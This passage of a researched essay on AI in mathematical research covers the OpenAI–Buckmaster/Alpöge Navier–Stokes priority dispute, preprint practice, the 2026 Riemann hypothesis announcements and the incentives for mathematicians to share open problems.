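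| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove him from his own work |
| The remark about Buckmaster's career | A threat | A badly chosen reply to a threat of unfounded accusations, which Bubeck retracted at once |
| Whether the pair's drafts helped | Buckmaster doesn't know | Nobody looked at them. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models, then denied any influence from the last two months of Codex prompts |

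The two accounts of authorship may refer to different papers, so they are closer than they first appear. In a post reported by TNW, Bubeck said he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, when he said that things "would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for someone at Anthropic to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster says the second offer was for him alone to write up the Navier–Stokes result. Both versions leave Alpöge off that paper, although the first text message, addressed to him, had offered him half the credit.

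Alpöge, who had kept quiet until OpenAI published, wrote that he did not care about authorship of the Navier–Stokes step and would have enjoyed collaborating. But he said he had overheard an offer of a Millennium prize if he came off the paper. Nobody else has confirmed that offer. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck and said OpenAI had offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either side's account of the calls.

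Each side has a point about the amount of human input. By OpenAI's own description, its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed ideas from group to group. That is a good deal of direction, even if none of it required knowing how to make a solution of the fluid equations blow up.

#### The route through a force

Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the route OpenAI chose. According to an earlier report in Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to forcing after learning of the pair's work. At a press briefing, Bubeck denied that their work had any influence. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that the company's Euler proof used entirely different methods from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

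The similarity is weak evidence of copying, since both teams could have taken the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's paper cites the Madrid group's work. Anyone who read Fefferman's statement would also have seen options C and D, and 10,000 agents can explore unfashionable routes that a person would skip. But a hint as small as "try it with a force" would have been valuable and would leave no trace in the finished proof. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler argument that he and Buckmaster had not published. He made no accusation on that basis, and two teams working from the same published programme could well arrive at similar arguments.

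Dated prompts could settle much of this. If OpenAI gave options C and D to some agents at the start, the pair's choice of route can't have redirected OpenAI later, though a hint might still have come before then. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit suggested that mathematicians demand that OpenAI make this information public, including when it sent each prompt and which agents and training data it used.

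#### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster asked on the calls whether the new model had access to his Codex sessions or had trained on them. He says he was told that it did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. He also wrote in his statement, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He was sharper after reading OpenAI's post, pointing out that the company had been training the model since 28 August, after he and Alpöge had found their result.

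OpenAI denied in its post that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was released, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. De-identifying a draft removes the information that identifies the user, but not the mathematics.

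The next day OpenAI went further. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement to *The New York Times*, which "categorically" ruled out any effect on the system, through training or otherwise, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months". Two months before 9 September is early July, so the denial covers the August breakthrough and everything written after it, but not most of the drafts from the year before the breakthrough. Those drafts would have been less useful to a rival, because the pair had not yet found a smooth force for Euler, but they would have shown which route the pair had chosen.

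OpenAI's Noam Brown added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Mills reports that, by default, OpenAI does not train on what its business customers enter, and that people with personal accounts can opt out of training. It is not clear which terms covered Buckmaster's use. TNW lists those terms among the facts that would settle the question, along with whether the data was eligible for training and whether OpenAI releases its agents' logs.

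The evidence so far favours OpenAI's claim that it did not copy the pair's proof. Its categorical denial covers the crucial weeks, it solved a different Euler problem by a different method, and its Navier–Stokes method developed from a published one. But only OpenAI holds the records that support the denial. A scientist who wants to know whether her unfinished work is safe in a company's tool has to take the word of a company that may be about to compete with her.

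### What a rumour was worth

Erdős needed Selberg's formula to extend Selberg's work, and Cao and Zhu had Perelman's preprints. If OpenAI's account is right, it started with none of the pair's mathematics and without a correct description of what they had proved. It knew only that somebody was thought to have solved very hard problems with AI, and this prompted the race.

The rumour probably did little for the model's mathematics. Huang had told GPT-5.5 Pro that the sum-product theorem was true, so it did not look for a proof in the wrong direction. OpenAI's agents had no such guidance, because the original rumour pointed in the wrong direction and the company had them work on both sides of the question anyway. The rumour mattered because it changed what people thought was worth attempting. Few companies would spend millions of dollars on a problem that had resisted mathematicians for about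 90 years if they expected nothing. Altman said as much when he explained that OpenAI was curious whether its models could also do it.

Programmers had noticed the same thing about software. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, cites Anil Madhavapeddy's observation that a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it, because anyone who hears the rumour can set agents to look. Willison asks whether news of an unpublished proof will have the same effect in mathematics. Tao fears that rumours will lead researchers to stop sharing promising directions, and this case provided a concrete example within days.

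OpenAI might have attempted the problem soon even without the rumour. It had a much stronger model to test, and a month later it published the results of running a model on about 4,000 problems. Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets and funder of a prize for AI mathematics, thought the same result was a few months away on ordinary hardware. The rumour may therefore have brought the attempt forward by only weeks or months. But even that could have mattered, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks on their write-up, and Tao thought nothing in principle stopped their method from reaching Navier–Stokes.

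The pair kept the Euler proof private for about two weeks after the Lean check, but this did not protect their next step. Publishing on 22 August might not have protected it either, since every laboratory would then have had the method and a strong hint about where to apply it. But it would have given them an undisputed date and made the later argument about what OpenAI had seen much simpler. They lost the time they needed to write a good paper, and most readers learned of their theorem as part of a story about someone else's theorem.

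### How other mathematicians responded

The people with the strongest claim to the method took no part in the dispute. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said that it would have been nice to do it themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. On 10 September the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) traced OpenAI's strategy to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society called the solution a milestone but considered others' lack of access to the model a major problem for open science.

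Researchers do not always get such prompt, public credit for earlier work. A month before, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University had objected to how OpenAI presented one of its ten August results, on sphere packing. He said the result relied on his 2016 paper and that the company was "running roughshod over the work of others who came before them". OpenAI replied that it would make updates consistent with academic practice. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had an advantage because two rival teams, one of them with a grievance, were telling journalists where the idea had come from.

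On 11 September Tao published the declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had written over the previous week. They did not name OpenAI or say who deserved credit for Navier–Stokes. They mainly objected that AI companies treat solving problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians use problems to reach understanding. Famous problems had served as landmarks because solving one usually required new insight, which the community then spent years simplifying and explaining until a student could learn it. Mass production of true-or-false answers, they wrote, "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

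Tao and his co-signatories also objected to rushed announcements that left no time to write up the result properly, isolate the new method or cite earlier work, which they said raised severe questions of attribution and plagiarism. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler paper fits that description as well as anything OpenAI published, although they blamed outside pressure. The medallists called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and explained that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills. They accepted that AI could improve mathematical study and asked mathematicians, companies and society to act urgently, but proposed no particular rules.

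On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work once the force is removed. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the University of Chicago's Luis Silvestre considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations still open. Most specialists had been working on that open problem all along, so they lost less than the headlines suggested. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme was about the force, and OpenAI had taken its final step.

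Howlett still described a "heated dispute" between the pair and the company on 21 September. There appears to have been no settlement or independent finding on the drafts since then.

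## Preprints: earlier for finished work, riskier for unfinished work

An early preprint would have established the date of Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof, but it would also have shown their rivals the method. Scientists have long disagreed about which effect matters more. In *PREreview of To Preprint or Not to Preprint*, Chim, Hinrichs and colleagues noted that the survey they reviewed described preprints as both protection from scooping and a scooping risk. They called the question unresolved and crucial.

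AI makes it more urgent to post a finished proof, because somebody else may find it next week. It also makes posting a partial proof riskier, because somebody else may complete it just as soon.

### How posting became normal

Physicists mailed each other drafts long before Ginsparg set up arXiv in 1991. The server put a public date on those drafts and let anyone read them. Mathematicians and computer scientists began using it too, and by 2002 Perelman could claim a proof of the Poincaré conjecture without sending anything to a journal. In *To preprint or not to preprint*, Ni and Waltman (2024) surveyed researchers whose papers had appeared in 2021 and early 2022. The United States and Europe led in adopting preprints, and the survey found them much more common in physics, astronomy, mathematics and computer science than in other fields.

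In 1961 the US National Institutes of Health began circulating unpublished manuscripts among groups of biologists, and more than 3,600 scientists eventually took part. But journals refused to publish papers that had already circulated, and the scheme collapsed in 1967. Biologists did not get a lasting server until Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory opened bioRxiv in 2013, followed by medRxiv, a sister server for medicine, in 2019. By March 2025, when a new organisation took them over, the two had hosted more than 325,000 preprints, according to Digital Scholarship's *openRxiv Launch to Sustain and Expand Preprint Sharing*. arXiv is still far larger. Between January 2018 and June 2024, authors posted 1.2 million papers on arXiv and 221,000 on bioRxiv, according to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, including Ginsparg.

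The pandemic brought many newcomers to preprints. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* reports a survey of 673 researchers who had posted preprints about the disease. Two-thirds posted their first preprint in 2020 or 2021, and only 18 percent had posted one before 2017. Medical researchers had little chance to start sooner because medRxiv had only just opened, but the disease also gave them an unusually strong reason not to wait for a journal.

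Most biomedical researchers have not taken up preprints. *An international, cross-sectional survey of preprint attitudes among biomedical researchers* draws on 730 replies from authors in a random sample of biomedical journals. Most knew what a preprint was, but most had never posted one. The lead author's wishes and the journal's policy most influenced the decision, so journals still affect whether biologists share early, as they did in 1967. Only 3.2 percent of the people invited replied, and they were probably more interested in preprints than their colleagues. If so, the true share of researchers who have never posted one is higher.

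### What authors want from a preprint

The 1,444 bioRxiv authors whom Fraser, Mayr and Peters (2022) surveyed in *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* posted mainly to make people aware of their work and to spread it faster.

Chemists put more weight on being first. ACS Axial's *Five key takeaways from the 2025 ChemRxiv community survey* reports that 60 percent of the chemistry server's users surveyed rated staking the first claim to new research as extremely or very important. Rapid sharing was rated that highly by 59 percent and feedback from peers by 43 percent. An author with half-finished work needs feedback above all, so its lower rating suggests that chemists mainly associate preprints with finished papers.

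When asked what kept them from posting more preprints, 28 percent of chemists named confidentiality, which in chemistry often involves patents and industrial partners. Fourteen percent were reluctant to share early drafts, and the same share doubted that preprints would bring citations.

Fear of being scooped comes up often in the literature on preprints, but it isn't always among researchers' top concerns. The researchers Ni and Waltman surveyed were most concerned that preprints are unreliable, that they reveal results before peer review, and that journalists may report them too soon. Life and health scientists stressed these concerns most. In their fields, a mistaken preprint about a drug, for example, can harm patients.

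Ni and Waltman also cite a 2020 survey in which authors who had never posted a preprint worried more about being scooped than authors who had. Scientists who post may learn that the risk is small, which would fit the rare losses that bioRxiv users reported. Or those with the most to lose may avoid posting. For example, a virologist racing many competitors might rightly fear being scooped and never post, while an ecologist with a private field site might rightly see little risk and post.

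All these answers come from authors who were thinking about human rivals, and those rivals needed months to use what a preprint revealed.

### Journals that accept the second paper

Some biology journals have tried to reduce the disadvantage of coming second. eLife and the EMBO Press journals do not reject a manuscript merely because a rival published similar findings while it was under review. EMBO Press also starts this protection on the day the authors post a preprint, so posting early does not weaken their case at the journal. Since 2018 *PLOS Biology* has considered papers that confirm a rival's result if the authors submit them within six months of the rival's publication.

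Such policies could remove much of the loss, since Hill and Stein traced most of the scooped papers' citation gap to the journals that published them. Their finding probably overstates what a policy can do, because the scooped papers that reached good journals may have been better to begin with. The scientist also has to trust the policy when she decides whether to post, and she can't be sure that her preferred journal will have one.

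The policies help researchers who have finished their work, such as a biologist who can offer readers a second, independent set of experiments, but editors can't protect a theorem that a mathematician has only half proved.

AI could also make a six-month window easier to abuse. A group that had read a rival's computational paper could repeat the analysis with AI in a few days, then submit the result and claim to have been scooped. To tell false claims from honest ones, an editor would have to ask for dated drafts or data, which a group that had been working honestly for a year would usually have.

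### Why more papers need not mean more openness

Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, reports that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields of mathematics. Combinatorics and metric geometry had changed most by August 2026, and algebraic geometry appeared to be following. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, hopes the rise comes from people solving problems faster but expects that poor papers account for at least part of it.

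Language models had raised researchers' output even before they could prove anything difficult, mostly by helping with the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues built a detector by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing its word choices with those in the originals. They counted researchers as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract, and compared their later output with that of similar non-adopters. They left out papers in core areas of AI because the field's growth would have distorted the comparison. Adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, a server for the social sciences.

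These figures don't prove that the models caused the increase. Researchers who were about to have a productive year may have been keener to try a new tool, and someone who posts more papers is more likely to have one flagged. The data also stop in June 2024, before models that reason at length came out, so they are weak evidence about the rise that Harlev describes.

The gains were largest for people who probably had the most trouble with English. Among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0 percent on arXiv and 89.3 percent on bioRxiv, compared with 23.7 percent on arXiv for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. When two scientists obtained the same result in the same week, the one who struggled with English used to be at a disadvantage in posting it first, and language models have reduced that disadvantage.

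None of this shows that scientists share more of their unfinished work. Suppose, hypothetically, that combinatorialists used to post 100 papers a month, 30 of which left an obvious next step for somebody else. If AI raises the total to 200 but only 15 leave such a step, other people have half as much to build on. A count of submissions could not distinguish this from a real growth in openness. The machine solutions to the problems that Anderson took from a combinatorics blog would each add a paper to the total, although the generous act was posting the questions in 2019.

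More papers also compete for the same readers. A preprint's date helps its author only if colleagues eventually notice the paper, and biologists already feared being ignored when far fewer people posted preprints. AI search may make little-known authors easier to find. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began reading slightly newer papers than people who came through Google. Authors who used language models also cited somewhat newer work and showed no extra preference for famous papers. But AI search may also lead a rival to a little-known author's unfinished proof that the rival would otherwise never have come across.

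### What arXiv turns away

Readers used to get some idea of a paper's quality from its prose. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without a language model, but a worse chance for papers written with one. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. They fear that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will look at the author's name and university instead, which would hurt the outsiders whom the models have helped.

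arXiv's volunteer moderators have to make similar judgements and have become stricter. Since October 2025 the computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them, because AI had made such papers easy to produce in bulk. Since January 2026 first-time authors have no longer qualified to submit with a university email address alone, and need a personal endorsement from someone established in the field.

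Some researchers think the screening goes too far. arXiv rejected a submission by Ulrike Hahn, a cognitive scientist, saying it did not "contain sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". Hahn (2026), in *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, objects that other scientists should decide this after reading a paper, and that preprints exist so they can do it quickly and in the open. She adds that journals' decisions are surprisingly poor indicators of quality, so journals are not an obvious standard to fall back on.

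Hahn's principle suits a server that receives a manageable number of papers. It is harder to apply when anyone can generate a plausible manuscript in an afternoon, because the readers who are supposed to judge the papers can't read them all. One rejection also doesn't show how often moderators turn away legitimate early work.

These rules pose little risk to a mathematician who has posted before and has a proof of half the cases, because her half is a complete theorem. They have more effect on essays that propose a research programme and surveys that end with a list of questions, which are also ways to share early work but are easy for a language model to imitate. A newcomer with a good partial result now also has to show it to an established person before she can get a public date for it. If she doesn't know anyone she trusts, the rule that keeps out machine-written papers also delays her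 claim.

### Two opposite pressures

Harlev has felt pressure to post finished work quickly. At a computer performance conference in early June 2026, most people in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, seemed to think that AI could not yet solve interesting problems in their field, and Harlev mostly agreed. Then GPT-5.6 proved a well-known conjecture, the Kingman bound for queues with many servers, on its first attempt. Harlev later used AI to solve another significant open problem and spent three weeks refining the proof with an adviser until they found what felt like the right idea behind it. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that somebody else would post a solution first.

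In the illustrative model above, an author who spends three weeks polishing a finished proof has about a 1 percent chance of losing the race in that time if a rival working independently needs five years on average. If she spends a year on it, the chance is 18 percent. If AI cuts the rival's average to six months, the chances rise to 11 percent for three weeks and 86 percent for a year. Because the proof is finished, she gains only a better paper by waiting, and she can post an improved version later under the same claim.

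Harlev thinks this ends badly for everyone. Mathematicians give credit for solving a significant problem first and little for explaining the solution clearly, so an ambitious author has reason to solve as many problems as possible and write them up just well enough. Once some do this, the others must follow or risk losing jobs to them. Harlev wants hiring committees and journals to decide what they value and announce it now, without waiting for the whole profession to agree.

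For unfinished work, the best evidence so far comes from younger mathematicians. Shortly before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 universities. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), quite a few respondents said they no longer dared to list future research directions at the end of their papers. Such papers still appear on arXiv and count towards the monthly total, but they no longer include the paragraph that told readers what to try next.

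The respondents had also seen finished work lose its value. One pure mathematician said several papers a collaborator was writing became unpublishable when companies announced their results during the year. That is a reason to post a complete paper the day it is ready, and perhaps to post a partial one before it loses its value.

In the illustrative model, that second response benefits the author only if she keeps most of the credit for her partial result after someone else finishes the work. People who delete their future directions apparently don't expect to keep that credit. Their fear may be exaggerated, as structural biologists' fear was in 2019. The survey doesn't report how many of them have changed what they write, and people upset about AI were more likely to answer it.

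Even a clear fall in the number of partial results on arXiv would be hard to interpret, because an author may post one complete paper instead of two for different reasons. AI may have let her finish within a week, which doesn't hurt her colleagues, or she may have held back the first half for a year out of fear, which hurts them a good deal.

### The hurried Riemann manuscript

On Friday 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the manuscript still unfinished. He had found the proof with Claude in about six weeks. The release consisted of a four-page note and nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to IANS (2026), with no paper that a person could read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library confirmed the next day that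 the proof was correct.

The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted on his blog Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a large family of related functions. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explained that the matter was urgent and that he was at a meeting of the society's board, about to chair a session lasting hours. Masullo had written the proof without AI. Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, had been checking it for months, and it was "so far looking good".

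The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, polish the writing and show the proof to enough people before announcing it. "Now it seems best to put out the current draft," Vakil wrote. He hoped people would check it quickly, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

The 940-page draft was the product of about 12 years' work, begun when Masullo was Conrad's doctoral student. Eight hours after the post, Vakil added that several people had already reported errors, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). They had found the errors with AI. In *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), the Chinese news agency 财联社 describes problems that the mathematician John Baez collected on his blog: one key calculation appeared to be wrong, and one inference did not hold. The part that should have drawn the final conclusion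 contained only placeholder text and did not yet state or prove the central theorem.

Masullo said afterwards that the paper was not fit to submit or circulate. He knew it contained many mistakes and had meant to spend about a year improving it, but he maintained that the mathematics was done and only the text was unfinished.

Masullo posted his 940 pages hours after Alpöge's release, too late to win priority for the Riemann hypothesis itself. The post could still establish priority for a wider claim, because Alpöge's proof covers the generalised hypothesis only for one class of functions. Its date also shows that the pages existed before anyone could have learned much from 17 million lines of code, so if Masullo eventually completes the argument, nobody can reasonably suspect that he took it from Claude.

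The drawback was that people first saw the work at its weakest, with a famous name attached. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a bad idea for Vakil to post the draft, because readers would take it as an endorsement from the president of the society. He had no objection to Masullo and Conrad posting it themselves. Calegari had heard rumours since about 2017 that Masullo claimed this result and several other celebrated ones, and he had doubted that anything would come of them, though he stressed that he had never met Masullo and might be wrong. He also disliked the way the press portrayed the two announcements as a "battle" between humans and machines.

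Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees in Persiflage. He argues that until recently nobody could have a proof without understanding it, but now that is possible, and Alpöge should not have thrown away a correct proof. In his view, Alpöge had not claimed credit for the theorem in the traditional sense, and mathematicians could now start working to understand it.

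The case supports one half of the argument about preprints quite well, since a machine's result led to a public post within hours instead of a planned year of private polishing. It is much weaker evidence that AI makes people withhold partial results. Masullo had kept his work within a small circle for years before any machine could have extended it, because he and Conrad wanted to be right.

Experts took more than three years to work through Perelman's 68 pages, while readers with AI found what looked like serious problems in 940 pages in about eight hours. Some of those objections may be wrong. Calegari did not take the several AI analyses he received of the draft at face value, because ChatGPT often raises grave objections to errors that are easy to fix. Still, an author who posts early can now expect detailed criticism almost at once. This benefit of sharing is limited, because she could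 run the same models on her draft in private and keep her method to herself.

By posting his manuscript, Masullo also gave his method to everyone who has such a model. Vakil invited people to fill the gaps, and anyone who accepts may complete a proof before Masullo does. Calegari thinks Masullo would deserve praise either for finishing a different argument on his own or for ideas rich enough to lead others to a new proof. The manuscript was still being heavily revised when Conrad spoke to reporters later in November.

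## Open problems and partial results in mathematics

Mathematics has long relied on people sharing questions in conference proceedings, on blogs and in the last pages of papers. Mathematicians who cut the "future directions" from their papers withhold such questions. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, explains that often nobody has tried an open problem yet, or the person asking expects that someone can make progress, though outsiders sometimes mistake open problems for confessions of failure or requests for help. He calls a problem list an invitation and thinks it is worth publishing even though someone else may then make the breakthrough its author had hoped for.

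Newcomers gain most from lists of open problems. A doctoral student can't yet tell a fruitful question from a dead end, so she relies on the judgement of someone who can. The lists also lead people who have never met to work towards the same goal. Mathematicians earn credit for asking good questions too. Poincaré's name stayed on the question he asked in 1904 even after Perelman answered it.

According to Cohn, whoever solves a listed problem owes something in return. The solver has benefited from other people's guidance, so she should do her best to help them understand her solution, and pose new problems when she can. Cohn spent many years on a sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, which won her a Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her proof opened up lines of work that he could join, and he considers it a gain for everyone, including himself.

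### The Erdős problems site

People have tried AI on Bloom's website of Erdős problems more than on any other list of problems. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* counts 1,179 conjectures in the collection, from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open and asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. By early 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through this kind of search. Google's Gemini settled problem 1089 by finding a passing remark in a 1981 paper.

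In January, Tao reported that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt. People on the Erdős Problems site had reconstructed the question Erdős intended, and they found similar results in the literature but not the same one.

Enthusiasts then began working through large numbers of problems from the list. Snyder's *Star Fleet Math* describes a program that runs up to 20 AI agents at once, each on its own problem. The paper also lists 27 proposed solutions. One of them, to problem 123, for which Erdős offered 250 dollars, illustrates how risky it can be to share a partial result. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be whole numbers greater than 1, no two of which share a prime factor. The question is whether every large enough integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form $a^i b^j c^k$, none of which divides another.

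Earlier mathematicians had reduced the problem to checking a finite interval of integers. To write a large integer $n$ in this form, they subtract a correction so that one of the three numbers divides the result, then divide by that number and repeat with the smaller integer. The method works once every integer from $N$ to $CN$ has been shown to have this form. For particular choices of $a$, $b$ and $c$, a computer could check that interval, but nobody had a construction that worked for all of them, so anyone who read the earlier work knew what was missing. Snyder's system produced a Lean proof that covers every such triple.

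Even so, the site still had many open problems. The DeepMind team counted 700 open conjectures on the list in January, and there were 652 in August. The two counts may follow different rules, and Bloom may have added problems in between, but a net fall of about 50 in seven months is modest. Most of the problems also matter little to anyone's career. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that they are mostly isolated questions whose solutions need not have wider implications. Researchers have much more to lose on a question that could support years of work.

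### Tao's argument

Tao (2026) addresses those questions in a four-part Mastodon thread posted on 8 September, the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. He begins by arguing that worthwhile problems are scarce. Anyone can invent endless problems, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of π, but most connect to nothing else, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from attempting them with known techniques. He compares mathematics to a country that is short of drinking water but surrounded by ocean.

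Difficulty used to help mathematicians find good problems. If a question resisted standard methods but seemed within reach of slightly better ones, trying to solve it would probably teach them something. Tao argues that AI has evened out these differences in difficulty across many areas. He also argues that nobody can see where AI's abilities end, because the technology changes quickly and AI companies disclose neither their failures nor how they reached their successes. He accepts that limits exist, since problems can be arbitrarily hard and some are undecidable.

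If machines can settle most questions people give them, the scarce knowledge is which questions to ask. A mathematician who shares a promising problem gives that knowledge away, and a company's agents may solve the problem before she has developed it. She therefore has a reason to keep it to herself. If enough people reason as she does, few good problems will be made public.

### Whether good problems are running out

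Mathematicians who dispute the scarcity of open problems point out that answers lead to new questions. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, considers the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that links number theory to other parts of mathematics. He says OpenAI's October release made very little progress on its general problems. Even if the company had solved all of them, he argues, saying that this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry. Juhász, in *Proofs and Prompts*, likewise argues that most solved problems lead to new ones, and that this will now happen faster.

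Tao (2026) agrees in *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides from October, that the space of problems is infinite, and he writes that the frontier will always expand. He worries about whether good problems will appear as fast as machines use them up, which depends on whether people understand the solutions. In another post that week in September, Tao (2026) wrote that a machine aimed straight at the goal can solve the problem without the "insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". Cohn similarly says that AI often produces cryptic solutions full of needless complications, which are miserable to read. The exchange he describes requires solvers to explain their proofs.

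The unit distance problem is evidence on the other side, since mathematicians soon used the idea behind its disproof to refute the sum-product conjecture. But in that case OpenAI had released a single result, and outside mathematicians had written a readable account of it. In October it released hundreds of papers at once, and Calegari calls them "atrociously written", though he finds tremendous ideas in some.

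*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a young mathematician whose project had been stuck for weeks because of a paper written entirely by AI. The paper bore directly on the project, but its main theorem was unintelligible and none of the paper's human authors could clarify it.

Easy problems are probably most at risk. Another mathematician in the same survey wrote a first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple, tedious calculations for a generalisation of an earlier result. A model could have done those calculations, but doing them gave the beginner a project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Problems suitable for a first paper have to be within a beginner's reach, which also puts them within reach of machines, and advanced researchers can't give beginners harder questions instead.

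### Where machines still fail

Difficulty was an imperfect guide even before AI, since dozens of problems listed as open on Bloom's site turned out to have been solved already. But hard problems also served as tests for new theory. One survey respondent says it is now harder to justify small steps towards a new method when a machine has already "bashed out" the problem the method was meant to solve.

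The best evidence on the limits of AI is *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom. From the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 percent), and the other four solved none.

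This result is evidence against the idea that machines can already finish almost any problem a mathematician names. OpenAI's internal model did somewhat better in October, when about one in eleven of the problems it attempted led to a paper. Tao also says in his slides that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

However, a low average doesn't tell a mathematician much about her own problem, because she needs to know whether it is one of the two or one of the 66. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announcements of AI successes as a numerator without a denominator, because companies seldom say how many problems they tried. They fixed the problems in advance and counted every failure, so their benchmark gives mathematicians a new way to judge difficulty, by showing which problems five models failed to solve and how much the attempts cost. A public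 list of the 3,600 or so problems on which OpenAI's model produced no paper would be at least as useful to a student choosing a thesis topic as the papers it did produce.

Such information would go out of date quickly. Companies can spend far more than 300 dollars on a problem and have stronger models than the public, while a doctorate takes several years. Tao seems to be right that nobody knows the limit well enough to plan around it, although it is lower than the year's headlines suggest.

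### What naming a problem costs

Someone who names a problem has more to lose if they hope to solve it themselves. Bloom mostly looks after questions that Erdős asked decades ago, so he loses little when a machine answers one. He has responded to AI by choosing the problems he finds most interesting for a public test in Lean, which any company can try. There is no public sign so far that curators have closed their lists, and they could not take back old questions anyway, such as the ones Anderson tried. If people do stop naming problems, the first sign readers notice will be a lack of new questions.

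Researchers with plans of their own have more to lose. Terence Tao said that OpenAI's October release disrupted some junior researchers' projects (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026).

Whether a mathematician shares an open question can depend on the quality of the solutions she expects from others. Suppose, in an invented example, that she values solving the question herself at 1 and reading someone else's clear solution at 0.3. If she keeps the question to herself, she has a 30 percent chance of solving it. If she shares it, her own chance falls to 25 percent because others may get there first, but there is a 30 percent chance that someone else will solve it and explain it well. Sharing the question is then worth $0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.34$, compared with 0.30 for keeping it private, so she shares it.

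Now suppose that machines solve nine out of ten questions that people name, which leaves her a 2 percent chance. If the machine proofs are clear, naming is worth $0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.29$, almost as much as silence. If they are hard to read and each is worth only 0.1 to her, naming is worth 0.11, and she keeps quiet. The solution rate on the Erdős benchmark was far lower than nine in ten, so the example exaggerates the danger for hard questions, but it may be about right for the sort of question a supervisor gives a first-year student.

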